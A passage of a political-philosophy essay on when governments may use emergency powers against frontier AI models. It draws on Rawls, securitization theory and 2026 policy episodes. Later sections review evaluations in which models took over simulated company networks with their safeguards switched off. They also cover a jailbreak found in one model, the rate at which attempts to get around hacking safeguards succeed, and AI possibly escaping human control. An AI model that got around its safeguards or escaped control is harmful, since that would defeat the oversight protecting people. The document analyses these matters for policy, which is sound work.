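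Rawls also imagines a democracy in a military rivalry with an autocracy. Its citizens are debating whether to renounce nuclear weapons and start reducing their own without waiting for the other side. The decision might be disastrous, and he thinks this is why citizens must be free to discuss it. He also thinks the government must carry out the decision once they have properly made it. A debate about giving up a lead in AI would be a close parallel, and on Rawls's view no official could stop it on the ground that a rival might win.

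Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People*, objects that this test may come too late. Extremists of the left and right used their freedom to speak and organize against Germany's Weimar Republic, and extremist parties also helped destroy the Second Spanish Republic. By the time the institutions had stopped working, little was left to save. Medina adds that the test fits badly with the rule in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which Rawls praised and which lets a government punish speech that is intended and likely to cause immediate lawless action. American courts have balanced free speech against other values through several wars, and American democracy has survived.

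Rawls limited his claim to countries with a vigorous democratic tradition, which Weimar Germany lacked. He also held that some restrictions in American history contributed nothing to meeting the emergency, so the country's survival does not show that they were needed. Medina is right about *Brandenburg*, though. A mob leader urging a crowd to burn down a building tonight is not causing a constitutional crisis, yet most people think the police may stop him. Rawls's test works better as a rule for political argument than for all speech.

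Rawls gave statesmen much more freedom in a supreme emergency. He thought Britain could perhaps have been justified in bombing German cities when it stood alone in 1940. Yet Parliament was still meeting and the courts were still open, so there was no constitutional crisis. In January 1941 the government banned the *Daily Worker*, a communist newspaper that opposed the war. Rawls's two standards together imply that this ban was unjustified, even though killing German civilians may have been justified.

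That sounds perverse, because death is worse than censorship. The best defense is that censorship, unlike bombing, removes the main check on the government's claim of a supreme emergency, since citizens need free debate to judge whether that claim is true. This explains why Rawls protected speech so strictly, but it doesn't justify bombing German civilians, and people who already think the supreme emergency exemption is too generous will find the exemption even more suspicious.

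### Sorting AI controls by the liberty they touch

The strictness of the standard therefore depends on what a control restricts. Rawls left each country's legislature to choose between private and public ownership of the means of production in light of its history and circumstances. He thought philosophical argument alone was unlikely to convince either side. So a company's right to own and sell an AI model is not a basic liberty, although officials still need a good reason to interfere with it.

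Rawls's remarks on advertising show how he would treat commerce. The law may punish false claims about a product and require labels that warn of its dangers, but it may not treat political or religious opinions this way. Requiring an AI company to disclose what its model can do is much like requiring a warning label.

Applied to the controls that governments have used or proposed for frontier AI, Rawls's distinctions give roughly this result:

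| Control | Liberty it touches | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties, early access for testers | Commercial freedom | An ordinary public justification |
| Suspending a commercial model | Commercial freedom | An ordinary public justification, with evidence about that model |
| Taking over a company | Ownership of the means of production | An ordinary public justification, decided by the legislature |
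| Forcing researchers to work | Liberty of the person, and often conscience | That it protects basic liberties |
| Banning research findings that bear on public policy | Freedom of thought | Probably a constitutional crisis |
| Banning criticism of the government's AI policy | Political speech | A constitutional crisis |

Compelled work restricts a basic liberty because it takes control of a person, not just an asset. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls accepted military conscription only where it is necessary to defend liberty itself. An order to supply an existing model to the army is therefore easier to justify than an order that forces an engineer to keep working.

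One order can restrict several liberties. For example, a minister might suspend a model and also forbid the company to discuss the suspension. The suspension needs an ordinary justification, but the ban on discussing it restricts political speech, because the company is a witness to how the government uses its power. Good reasons for the suspension are therefore not enough to justify the ban.

The people who use the model also have a claim. Rawls treats a liberty as basic if citizens need it to develop and exercise two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of the good life. People developed and exercised these powers before chatbots existed, so access to an AI model is not basic on this test. *What Are Basic Liberties?* argues that the test is too strict, since some people exercise these powers even under governments that deny them the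 vote. The paper proposes asking instead whether a liberty makes people more likely to exercise the two powers.

Under this looser test, an order withdrawing one model would still restrict only commerce, because users can switch to another. An order withdrawing every capable model, in a country where most people relied on them to follow politics, would come much closer to limiting freedom of thought. The paper also counts a liberty as basic if restricting it would breach the principle of legitimacy, as a ban on political satire would. By this reasoning, a government could not withdraw a chatbot for making jokes about the president, even if it could withdraw one for enabling hacking.

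### The hard case of publishing model weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it and remove its safeguards. Publishing weights could be seen as speech, because they are information, or as something like selling a product, because they also work like a machine. Lawyers and programmers have long argued over the same question about software code.

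For Rawls, calling the publication of model weights "speech" would settle little. He cited with approval the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's warning that a theory based on the distinction between speech and action depends entirely on where one draws the line. Whether an activity belongs to the core of free speech depends on the role it plays in citizens' judgment of their institutions. Model weights are billions of numbers that contain no argument about justice, so on that ground publishing them falls outside the core.

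Publication does serve that core indirectly. Outside researchers who have the weights can test an official claim that a model can break into hospital computer systems, and they can look for political bias that the developer has trained into the model. A ban on publication would leave everyone else dependent on the government and the developer for this information.

Rawls's three conditions for regulating political speech in elections can also help assess emergency controls on AI, although he did not write them for this purpose. The rules must not favor any political doctrine, impose an undue burden on any group, or be considerably more restrictive than a known alternative that works equally well. A temporary limit on publishing the weights of one model could meet these conditions if independent researchers, including critics of the government, could still test the model in a secure facility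 and publish what they found. A ban on all open weights, or one that exempted the government's friends, would not meet them.

Opponents will say that supervised access is a poor substitute, because whoever runs the facility chooses the researchers. This serious worry is a reason to let a university or a court choose them instead. But publication is irreversible, so any restriction has to come before it. Rawls treats freedom of the press from prior restraint as a fixed point "except for special cases". That exception plausibly covers weights that give their holder a working weapon, but not a paper explaining why the government has exaggerated the danger.

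### Six reasons for a 45-day suspension

Suppose a statute lets a minister suspend an AI model for up to 45 days. The minister suspends a model that is already on sale and gives six reasons:

1. Government testers used the model to break into copies of hospital systems in nine attempts out of ten, and the company got the same result when it repeated the test.
2. Hospitals need about six weeks to install the software that fixes the weakness.
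3. God gave reason to human beings alone, and machines should not imitate it.
4. Trillions of people may live in the future, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs any cost today.
5. A pause will help smaller companies catch up.
6. The company's chief executive has undermined confidence in the government by attacking its AI policy.

The first two reasons meet the standard of public reason. Protecting patients is a political value that people of any faith or none can accept, and the company has confirmed the evidence. The second reason also explains why the order lasts 45 days rather than a year, and anyone can check it by asking the hospitals.

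The third fails because it depends on a religious doctrine that many reasonable citizens reject. The minister may say it in a speech if he also gives reasons like the first two. The fourth fails for the same reason, although it is secular and includes a calculation. Rawls thought of a political society as lasting over generations, so a minister can appeal to the safety of the citizens' descendants. But a theory that lets huge numbers of possible future people outweigh almost any present claim is as much a comprehensive doctrine as a religion is.

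The fifth appeals to fair competition, which is a proper political value but does not support this order. A government worried about competition can use competition law, which does not need emergency speed. The company could fairly complain that the minister was using a safety power to help its rivals.

The sixth ground is the worst because it treats political speech as an injury to the state, which Rawls thought a free society must never do. He regarded the absence of a crime of seditious libel (defamation of the government) as a fixed point of free speech. A suspension on this ground would revive that crime for companies.

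The first two reasons may be enough to justify the order by themselves, so the bad ones do not automatically make it unjustified. But Rawls requires officials to be sincere, and the sixth reason makes it doubtful that the minister is. One test is whether he would have suspended the same model if the chief executive had praised him. The first reason also becomes much weaker if rival models still on sale can break into the same hospitals, because the order would then cost the company 45 days of sales without making the hospitals much safer. Anthropic made a similar point about its own suspension in June 2026, saying that rival models could reproduce the results that led to it.

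### Is public reason too vague, too slow or blind to conflict?

Critics have long complained that public reason does not settle hard questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this complaint, that public reason may be indeterminate and give no answer, or inconclusive and support several. Public reason is inconclusive about how long a suspension should last, since reasonable people could defend 30 days or 60. Rawls thought this was normal. In his view, when political values seem evenly balanced, citizens vote for the ordering they sincerely think most reasonable, and the result is legitimate even if it is mistaken.

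This reply works for legislatures but much less well for emergencies, when one minister may decide without a vote. Public reason can rule out the minister's worst arguments but still leave that one person a wide range of choices. The natural remedy is for the legislature to vote beforehand on who decides, for how long and on what kind of evidence.

Officials can meet Rawls's standard of public reason even in a crisis, because it concerns the reasons they would offer if they stated them and doesn't require a debate. A minister could meet it at midnight without consulting anyone, and writing down the first two reasons for the suspension would take ten minutes. The objection that public reason is too slow has more force against the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thinks people can justify norms only by arguing them out with one another. Even so, a delay of a few days is different from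 giving no reasons at all, and officials who have time to draft an order and threaten penalties, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, have time to add a paragraph explaining why.

A deeper objection is that public reason misunderstands politics. Schmitt thought the basic political distinction is between friend and enemy. On this view, an appeal to reasons that all can accept hides a struggle over who will rule. The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe borrowed part of this argument for the democratic left in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000). She wants opponents to treat one another as adversaries with a right to fight for their views. She also argues that drawing a line between reasonable and unreasonable citizens is a political act, which Rawls presents as a requirement of morality.

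In his short direct response, Rawls observes that people who see politics as a relation of friend or foe will reject public reason, and that political liberalism "does not engage those who think this way". This refusal to argue will not persuade a follower of Schmitt.

Mouffe's version deserves a better answer because the danger she describes is easy to imagine. An official could dismiss people who want to halt all AI development, or who want no limits at all, as unreasonable and therefore not worth answering. But in Rawls's theory, unreasonable citizens keep their rights. The crisis test protects people who call for revolution, so it also protects people who call for faster or slower AI development. Rawls also expects citizens to keep disagreeing after they have heard one another's reasons. However, he gives the people he calls unreasonable no say in whether the justification succeeds, and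 Mouffe's criticism stands on that point.

Schmitt could still ask who decides that a constitutional crisis exists. Rawls admitted he had no systematic account of how such a crisis differs from an ordinary emergency, and he named no official or court to judge it. He thought we can often tell the two apart by looking at historical cases. If the official who wants to restrict speech also decides whether a crisis exists, the test protects very little, because a president who believes his critics are endangering the country will easily believe they are endangering its institutions too.

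## How issues become security emergencies

A president can decide alone that the country faces a crisis, but still needs other people to act as if it does. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main statement of securitization theory, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how leaders get people to do this. They wanted to know why some claims of emergency succeed and others fail, and thought scholars could study this without first settling whether the danger is real.

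### The Copenhagen account, step by step

Buzan and his coauthors placed public issues on a scale. At the bottom, the government takes no interest in an issue. In the middle, the issue competes with others for money and votes. At the top, leaders treat it as a question of survival, so it comes before everything else and officials may break ordinary rules. The number of deaths does not determine where an issue falls. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year and remain a matter for traffic law, while the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and led to a war and new surveillance powers.

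An issue becomes a security emergency when a speaker with some authority, usually a political leader or senior official, says that the survival of something valuable is in danger. Buzan and his coauthors call the valuable thing the referent object. It is often the state, but it can be a nation, a religion or the human species. A convincing claim usually includes a point of no return and a way out, as in "if we do not act this month, it will be too late".

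Wæver took the idea of a speech act, something people do by speaking, from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise. Similarly, a minister who calls migration a threat to national security has claimed a right to handle it by unusual means. At this stage it is only a claim, which the Copenhagen scholars call a securitizing move.

The move succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, requires a shared understanding "within a political community to treat something as an existential threat". The audience might be voters, a parliament or a group of generals, depending on whose agreement the speaker needs. Once it agrees, the speaker can take measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights.

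In some fields, officials no longer have to make the case for priority each time. Buzan and his coauthors give the example of the Netherlands, where much of the land lies below sea level and the word "dikes" is enough to establish priority. The same is true of armies and intelligence agencies in most countries.

The last step is desecuritization, the return of the issue to ordinary politics. Wæver preferred this because calling something a security matter gives state leaders a special right to decide it. Communist governments in Eastern Europe used such claims against dissidents. Wæver thought that West Germany's policy of détente helped to weaken these claims, because an East German government that felt less threatened from abroad had less excuse for repression at home. He did not want leaders to avoid security claims in every case, since a country under attack from a ruthless invader may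 have no alternative.

### Balzacq on audience and context

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq proposed the main revision in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005). He thought the Copenhagen scholars treated the security claim too much like a ceremony, in which the right person says the right words and the result follows. A political speaker has to persuade people, and his success depends on what they already fear, what has just happened to them and how much they trust him.

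Balzacq also distinguished moral support, which comes from the public, from formal support, which comes from a body that can authorize the measure, such as a legislature. A leader usually wants both but often needs only formal support. In February 2003 about a million people marched in London against invading Iraq, and a month later the House of Commons voted for the war.

A government can also influence what its audience knows. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that if the state moves AI development into classified programs, people cannot test an abstract threat against direct experience, so they have less reason to doubt it. The executive order of June 2026 works partly in this way, since officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers.

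### From Mythos to the June directive

Anthropic, a private company with technical authority, was the first to warn of a danger to software that banks, hospitals and nearly everyone else depend on, when it announced Mythos in April 2026. It took the unusual measure of withholding Mythos from the general public.

By June 2, the speaker was the president. His order was about national security and American dominance in AI, so the concern had shifted from protecting everyone's software to protecting one country's position. He did not say that the United States' survival was at risk, and he chose a voluntary review.

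The directive of June 12 was much harsher, and its audience is hard to identify. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued it by private letter and did not try to persuade the public. Anthropic disputed the danger but obeyed under threat of penalties, so its compliance is poor evidence that it accepted the claim of danger. Congress did not vote on the directive.

The officials themselves did accept a claim of danger. On this reading, Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak in Fable, was the speaker and the administration was the audience. Congress had also given general formal support when it passed the 2018 export control law that Lutnick cited, though legislators could not have had an opinion about Fable at the time.

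This makes the case an awkward fit for the original theory. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, note that securitization can also happen through practice, when officials handle an issue as a threat. June 12 fits that description better than one based on a speech and an audience. The extraordinary step was using a familiar export tool against an AI model.

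Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, but the issue did not fully return to ordinary politics, because Anthropic's promises to officials remained in place and the administration kept its review framework secret. Wæver calls such a return desecuritization, and here it would have meant an open debate, probably in Congress, about what the government may do the next time a company releases such a model.

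### Senator Sanders's national emergency

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president has the power to do this, so the speech had no legal effect.

Sanders's declaration of an AI emergency was a fairly complete securitizing move. He has spent decades in Congress, and he named several things in danger, including jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that his greatest concern was the future of humanity. As a way out, he proposed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He admitted that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

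Part of the audience already agrees with Sanders. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In Balzacq's terms, Sanders has some moral support but no formal support, since Congress has not passed his ban. He plans to try again in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes the speech as part of a political strategy built around human survival.

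Scholars would disagree about how to classify the speech. For Buzan and his coauthors, securitization succeeds once an audience accepts enough of the claim to make emergency measures possible, even if nobody takes them. The security scholar Rita Floyd sets a stricter test. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she says securitization is complete only when the speaker, or someone under the speaker's power, also changes behavior in response. By her test, Sanders has made only a rhetorical claim.

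The senator was also asking Congress to pass a law, which is ordinary politics. A ban on superintelligence would be a drastic law, but legislators would debate it in public and could repeal it. Lutnick's directive restricted far less but bypassed that process. An official's quiet use of an existing power can raise more concern about legitimacy than a senator's use of the word "emergency".

### Floyd's theory of just securitization

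Buzan and Wæver described how people create emergencies but gave no test for when they should. Floyd supplied one in *The Morality of Security* (2019), adapting the rules that philosophers use to judge wars. She lists eleven criteria, which Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarizes. Five concern the decision to begin:

1. Just reason. There must be a real danger, likely enough to matter, to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individual people.
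2. Just referent. The thing under threat must be worth defending because it serves basic human needs. A state has to meet the minimum needs of its own people and respect those of outsiders.
3. Right intention. The people who declare the emergency must sincerely mean to protect the thing they named.
4. Proportionality. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and only the removal of the danger counts as good.
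5. Chance of success. Emergency action must have a reasonable chance of working, and a better chance than less harmful options.

Another three govern conduct during the emergency:

6. Appropriate measures. Officials should aim only at the danger that justified the emergency.
7. Necessity. The measures must be effective, cause as little harm as possible and hurt the protected thing less than giving up the emergency would.
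8. Discrimination. Officials must respect certain human rights throughout.

The remaining criteria concern the end:

9. Timing. A justified emergency must end when the danger is gone, and an unjustified one must end at once.
10. Action. Leaders should ideally announce the end in public, and should drop the emergency language and measures immediately.
11. Long-term aim. They should repair the damage so that the emergency does not flare up again.

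Floyd considers measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable, largely because of the harm they do. A temporary halt to the sale of one AI model would hardly qualify, but her criteria are still a useful checklist for judging it. If Anthropic was right that weaker models on the market could find the same flaws as Fable, suspending Fable had little chance of success, which is the test in her fifth criterion.

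Floyd's theory covers more dangers than Walzer's. Walzer accepts a supreme emergency only when a catastrophe is both imminent and horrifying, whereas Floyd requires a sufficiently probable threat and extends protection to individuals and ecosystems. But she permits less once the emergency has begun, since Walzer's exemption allows the deliberate killing of civilians. Her limits are not always stricter than those of other theorists, though. She holds that torture is sometimes permissible, according to McDonald's (2020) review of *The Morality of Security*, while Rawls ruled out torturing prisoners of war even in a supreme emergency.

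Walzer and Floyd also differ about guilt. Walzer thinks the leader has done wrong even when he was right to act, whereas Floyd thinks he has done something permissible, although the eleventh criterion requires him to make repairs.

Public reason overlaps with Floyd's theory mainly on sincerity, which Rawls also required of officials. The biggest difference is that Floyd does not require officials to justify themselves to anyone. A minister could have sound evidence of a deadly danger, choose the mildest effective measure, respect everyone's rights and never say why. That minister could meet all of Floyd's criteria for beginning and conducting an emergency but would not satisfy public reason, because citizens would have no reasons to assess.

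Floyd left out two requirements that might have closed this gap. Most just war theories require a legitimate authority, but she dropped that condition because groups other than states can also declare emergencies. She also doesn't require the audience to accept the emergency, which the criminologist Ian Loader, in the same symposium, finds surprising. Floyd thinks the duty to meet basic human needs achieves the same thing. This seems doubtful, since a government can meet people's needs and still owe them an explanation.

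An audience's acceptance would not be enough either. Congress authorized the use of force against Iraq in October 2002 after officials warned of weapons that turned out not to exist. The audience accepted the claim, but the claim would have failed Floyd's first criterion because the danger was not real. Judging the claim by public reason would also involve asking whether officials had relied on sound evidence.

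Loader doubts that Floyd's rules would guide anyone in a real emergency. Officials often deny that they are declaring an emergency, so they can say the rules do not apply. Weighing evidence and comparing options also takes time, and officials who claim an emergency are saying there is no time for this. Loader would rather strengthen the ordinary democratic institutions that can handle dangers before anyone resorts to emergency powers. McDonald raises a different problem, that many securitization scholars will reject the idea of an "objective" threat altogether.

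### Sears on threats to all humanity

If advanced AI could kill everyone, governments should in theory have the strongest possible reason to cooperate to prevent it. The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears studied why governments so rarely cooperate against such threats. The memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987–2023)* summarizes his doctoral dissertation.

Sears used Buzan and Wæver's term "macrosecuritization" for treating something larger than a state, in this case humanity, as the thing to protect. No world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to agree. They may see a technology as a threat to everybody that all states should respond to with restraint, or as a threat to their own country because an enemy may get it first. Sears found that when the second view prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and the great powers fail to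 act together.

He examined three cases. The first was the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 the United States offered to hand control to an international authority, but would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. The second was the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated between 1968 and 1972. The third was AI from 2014 onward.

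Sears proposed three things that decide which story wins:

- how stable the balance of power between states is
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each story have over the government
- what leaders themselves believe about the threat

The biological weapons case is the most hopeful of the three, but it is a weak guide to AI. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones and saw little military use for germs. Advanced AI promises great military and commercial value, so states would give up far more by renouncing it. The convention also failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program.

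*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons have lasted. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. First, when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered all humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and by the time most people agreed, governments had built their defenses around it. Second, the bomb seems to make major wars rarer while making the worst war far more destructive, which looks worth the risk in any given year. AI companies and governments could reason the same way, accepting a small risk with each new model until the total risk is large.

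In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry ask whether this remedy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Humanity has no parliament, so no audience can refuse those who claim to act for it. A worldwide emergency could therefore escape the checks that citizens have on their own governments.

### The race with China

Critics say that talk of an AI race turns a shared danger into a contest between nations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat choices with several reasonable answers as yes-or-no questions about national survival. Companies have learned to appeal to national security too. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, Amazon replied that "policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve national security. Amazon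 was using security to argue for fewer restrictions on companies, whereas the June directive used it to justify more.

The charge can be true even if no one is lying. China is building powerful AI, so an American official who worries about that is responding to a real rival. But each government's precautions give the other new evidence of a race, and officials on both sides who want a joint limit lose influence.

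Emergency measures that a state takes for its own security can also help other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and makes its developers add safeguards, which also deny the tool to terrorists elsewhere. An American rule that protects model weights from Chinese spies also protects them from criminals. The danger comes when a state's main aim is to beat its rival, because it may then arm faster, take fewer precautions or attack the rival's data centers.

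### Studies of how governments describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans frame AI by analyzing 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and news media. They looked for threat language, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, and risk language, which describes possible future harms and recommends precautions. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

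Views within the government differed. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the coded passages and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The commission's report also mentioned China 696 times. Scientific groups more often presented AI as a danger to all humanity, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* presented China as the threat and the "free world" as what needed defending.

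Some of this contrast comes from the choice of texts, since a commission on national security would be expected to discuss armies more than an order addressed to civilian agencies would. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suspected that the party in power made a difference, but had too few documents to be sure. Their finding that many controls can be imposed without an emergency is more useful for policy. A rule that developers report their training runs and test results resembles what governments already ask of drug makers and airlines.

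Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's central government presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilize local officials, companies and intellectuals behind its national plan. An authoritarian government therefore also has an audience, although that audience cannot vote it out.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that the United States, China and the European Union all present AI as a security concern but respond through different institutions. American policymakers treat the dangers as probabilities that agencies and markets can manage. Chinese policymakers treat them as challenges to social stability and national development, which call for broad state control. The EU relies heavily on product-safety law, which requires makers of high-risk systems to show that their products meet set requirements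 before sale. The paper's account of the United States already looks dated, because Lutnick's directive of June 2026 was a sudden order to one company and had little to do with managing probabilities across a market.

### When refusing the label is costly

Securitization scholars usually suspect that an alarm is exaggerated. Loader compares this habit to the study of moral panics, in which sociologists assume the reaction was excessive and rarely ask whether it might have been justified. Balzacq also warned against this habit, because some dangers can wreck a society whatever people call them.

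Delaying emergency measures can lead to deaths. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a British parliamentary committee in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have cut Britain's coronavirus death toll by at least half. His estimate depends on a model that others dispute, but few people now think Britain acted too soon that March. If an AI system could shut down hospitals across a country, officials who refused to call it an emergency for fear of abusing their power would also be responsible for the resulting harm.

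Floyd goes further in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* and argues that declaring an emergency can be a duty. She holds that it becomes one when governments have tried feasible, less harmful measures at least once and failed. Before then, leaders may declare an emergency if it has the best chance of working, but they do not have to. She allows an exception when there is plainly no time to try anything else, as when missiles are already in the air.

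Under Floyd's rule, the United States has no general duty to declare an emergency over AI, because ordinary measures would have to fail first and Congress had not enacted them by December 2026. People who expect AI to escape human control soon will say the threat is as immediate as missiles already in the air. The rule cannot settle whether they are right, because that depends on the evidence about the danger, and experts disagree about what the evidence shows.

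## Can a disputed forecast of catastrophe justify coercion?

Leading researchers disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Rawls held that officials should rely only on uncontroversial science. Read strictly, this rule would never allow a minister to suspend an AI model because of a forecast of catastrophe, even if the forecast later proved correct.

### How much agreement a government needs

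Several philosophers have developed Rawls's remark into the scientific consensus view, which holds that a factual claim may justify coercion only if the relevant experts agree that it is true. The view explains why a government may set aside some sincere objections. Some parents believe that vaccines cause autism, but researchers have disproved this, so a health ministry need not treat the question as open.

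In *Public justification and expert disagreement over non-pharmaceutical interventions for the COVID-19 pandemic*, Dahlquist and Kugelberg (2021) argue that this standard would have made a timely response illegitimate. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and banned gatherings before scientists agreed that these measures would work. Dahlquist and Kugelberg cite a modeling study estimating that such measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early summer. A government that waited for agreement would probably have acted too late.

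Accepting this result, which Dahlquist and Kugelberg call the libertarian conclusion, means saying that governments should have held back. The same reasoning would also rule out much of what governments ordinarily do, because experts disagree about drug laws and obesity policy too. An exception for emergencies would not rescue the consensus view, because officials would still need some way to tell plausible claims from baseless ones. Requiring agreement only on basic facts would not be enough either. Scientists agreed that the virus caused a harmful disease, but that agreement did not settle whether governments should close schools or disinfect trains.

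Dahlquist and Kugelberg propose the negative consensus view instead. A factual claim may justify coercion if it meets two conditions:

1. Research that follows reasonable scientific methods gives the claim some support, or at least makes it a reasonable hypothesis.
2. The relevant scholars do not agree that the claim is false.

New York reportedly spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2020 disinfecting its subway. Early studies had detected coronavirus on objects up to a week after researchers put it there, but later work suggested that people rarely catch it from surfaces. On the negative consensus view, the city could legitimately start cleaning, but would have to stop once scientists agreed it was pointless. Meeting the two conditions does not make a policy wise or even legitimate, because all reasonable citizens must also be able to accept its aims, and its burdens must be proportionate.

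In *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, Reid (2024) doubts that theories of public justification can handle expert knowledge. If reasonable citizens must accept what experts tell them, people who cannot check the claims must defer or be considered unreasonable. If citizens may reject whatever experts still dispute, almost any factual belief counts as reasonable and the theory gives little guidance. Reid considers the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's suggestion that ordinary people can judge experts by their credentials, their honesty and how far they agree with one another. He thinks this is much easier for climate change, where the main findings are stable, than it was for Covid-19.

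AI is an even harder case because security engineers, virologists and machine-learning researchers each know only part of the subject, and many of the best-informed people work for the companies whose models they are judging. Cotra, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models and companies' safety claims, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside scientists have far less information than company staff and far less to gain from going faster. On the other side of Reid's dilemma, researchers in such a young field have refuted very little, so the second condition of the negative consensus view excludes almost nothing.

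The dilemma is less severe if officials have to defend specific claims, because experts agree much more about some parts of the forecast than others. "This model is an imminent catastrophic risk" could mean that the model can break into well-defended computer systems, that it can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or that it may escape human control. An official needs evidence for at least one of these dangers and evidence that an order would reduce it.

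### Hacking

The evidence is strongest for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

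GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists the test's limits: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

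*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, is consistent with those findings. It tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, which Irregular calls elite.

Experts could probably agree that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network when the model's safeguards are off and nobody is defending the network. If they did, even the scientific consensus view would let a government rely on that claim. A minister who says that criminals could use the public version against a hospital with its own security staff is claiming much more. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of attempts to get around the hacking safeguards, up from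 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one attempt in twelve still gets through in these tests, the minister's claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but only the negative consensus view would let him act on it.

### Biological weapons

The best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology found that it helped less than experts had expected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modeled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models, with safety filters off, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did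 not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

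So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, so more skilled users might have gained more. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

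Before the results were known, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records overestimated the danger, predicting that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish. The testers of Zero Energy made the opposite mistake, expecting their network to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Because experts erred in both directions, officials should give more weight to a good test than to a prediction of its result.

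No scientific consensus supports the claim that a current model would greatly help a beginner make a weapon. The negative consensus view admits the claim, because the pooled estimate gives it some support and nobody has run a comparable public trial on newer models. The view might even admit a claim that the 2025 models tripled a beginner's success, because AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests and one trial with contrary results is not a consensus. Reid worries about this kind of permissiveness.

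### Loss of control

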